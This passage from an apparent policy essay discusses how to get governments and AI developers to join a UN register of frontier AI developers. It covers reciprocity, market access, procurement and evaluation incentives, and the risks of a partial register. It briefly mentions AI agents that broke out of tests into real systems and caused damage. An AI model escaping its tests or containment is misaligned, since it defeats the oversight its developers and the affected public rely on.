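Direct filing by the companies that signed in Paris would bring in four developers, whereas the Call's 20 governments could bring in only one. This is a good reason to let companies file without going through their governments. Adding only one of the two large powers, whichever it is, leaves half the list missing.

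Rules on where companies must file would change some of these counts. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so if Britain took part and companies had to file wherever their training staff worked, Google would appear on the register without American consent. Britain signed the Paris Call and plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. But a government that made an American company file against Washington's wishes could expect a dispute with the United States.

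### What might bring them in

**Reciprocity** would appeal most to governments that fear being the only ones to disclose. A treaty could be written to take effect only once both the United States and China had joined. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 has a similar condition, requiring 44 named countries to ratify it, and 30 years later it has still not entered into force. A register would do better to start with the countries willing to join. It could publish names and contact offices as they arrived, but keep American and Chinese computing figures sealed until both countries had submitted them.

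**Market access** has the best record of these incentives. From 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention barred its members from trading certain chemicals with countries that had not joined. American chemical companies estimated that up to $600 million a year of their exports was at risk. They lobbied for ratification, accepting declarations and even inspections, because they would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it entered into force.

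Europe, Britain, Canada and Japan could similarly require developers to register before selling a model there. They would again have to accept an automatic receipt as registration. The greater danger is US retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A one-page form seems unlikely to cause a trade war, but he might object to the principle of requiring registration.

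Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, argues against waiting for a worldwide agreement, which he says would take years. He says the EU and the United States could hold developers to account now by enforcing existing law, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right about disciplining companies, but enforcement would not tell a health ministry in Nairobi, for example, whom to contact.

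**Procurement** is gentler, because a government that buys AI could ask bidders for their registration number without regulating anyone. If Pellworm Labs made a 10 per cent profit on government work, a single contract worth $620,000 a year would cover its $62,000 filing cost. The Call's 20 governments could adopt such a rule without a treaty, and most of them will keep buying software from American companies for the foreseeable future. The rule would give little reason to register to a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, or to a laboratory with nothing yet to sell.

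**Evaluation results** would attract governments more than companies. A country that cannot test frontier models itself would gain enough from another country's detailed findings to justify filing a short annual declaration. The Paris signatories intend to publish only non-sensitive findings, which anyone can read without registering. To be an inducement, the results shared through the register would have to include sensitive findings, and the institutes that hold those may have promised developers confidentiality. Companies might gain if countries accepted one another's tests, since Pellworm could then submit its model once instead of in five countries.

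Poorer governments may need money more than inducements. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, proposes a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for these governments to take part in the UN's AI meetings. A small part of such a fund could pay for a national contact point.

**A major incident** could change positions faster than any of these. The Call followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real systems, and its signatories gave those events as a reason for acting. Trump began to favour guardrails while technology outages in the United States were causing him political trouble, but he turned to Xi rather than the UN. A country whose company had caused a disaster might also become more secretive, especially if other countries sought compensation.

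If governments want to act after an incident, a finished draft will help. They agreed on the nuclear notification convention so soon after Chernobyl partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before. An AI form, a list of contact points and a tested procedure could likewise be ready beforehand, even if only 20 countries were using them.

### Is a partial register worth having?

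The case for starting with a partial register rests on the Medicare incident, in which OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox. Australia signed the Call, so a directory run by the signatories would probably include its duty number. An American company could use that directory whether or not its government had joined. The directory is the half of the register that might have helped, and it depends on participation by the countries where AI agents do damage. Nearly all of these countries could take part at once.

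The register would also have fewer gaps than the participation test suggests if some governments stayed out, because the secretariat could still use published lists. Some of the older UN registers began with modest participation and grew. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a later American administration might be interested in a register that was already working.

The argument against an incomplete register is that readers will assume it covers the whole field. Suppose that only the four companies from the Paris Call filed. The register would show two American developers, one French, one Canadian and none from China. Anyone who calculated national shares from it would conclude that France and Canada together had half of the world's frontier developers. If a journalist or a minister quoted that figure, the UN's name would make it more believable.

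If participation is partial, the companies that register will also tend to be those with the least to hide. They would bear the cost and the publicity, and legislators looking for companies to regulate would find them first. A company might also advertise its entry as a seal of approval. American firms have sold official-looking certificates of registration with the Food and Drug Administration, although the agency does not issue such certificates.

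Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses. A register that lists a third of developers is still useful to someone looking up one of them, but statistics based on that third are worse than none. The secretariat should therefore add known developers from public sources, marked "has not filed", and forbid companies from presenting an entry as approval. It should publish no national shares until both the United States and China take part. It should also show on every page an estimate of how many developers are missing, such as "4 of about 12" for the four Paris companies.
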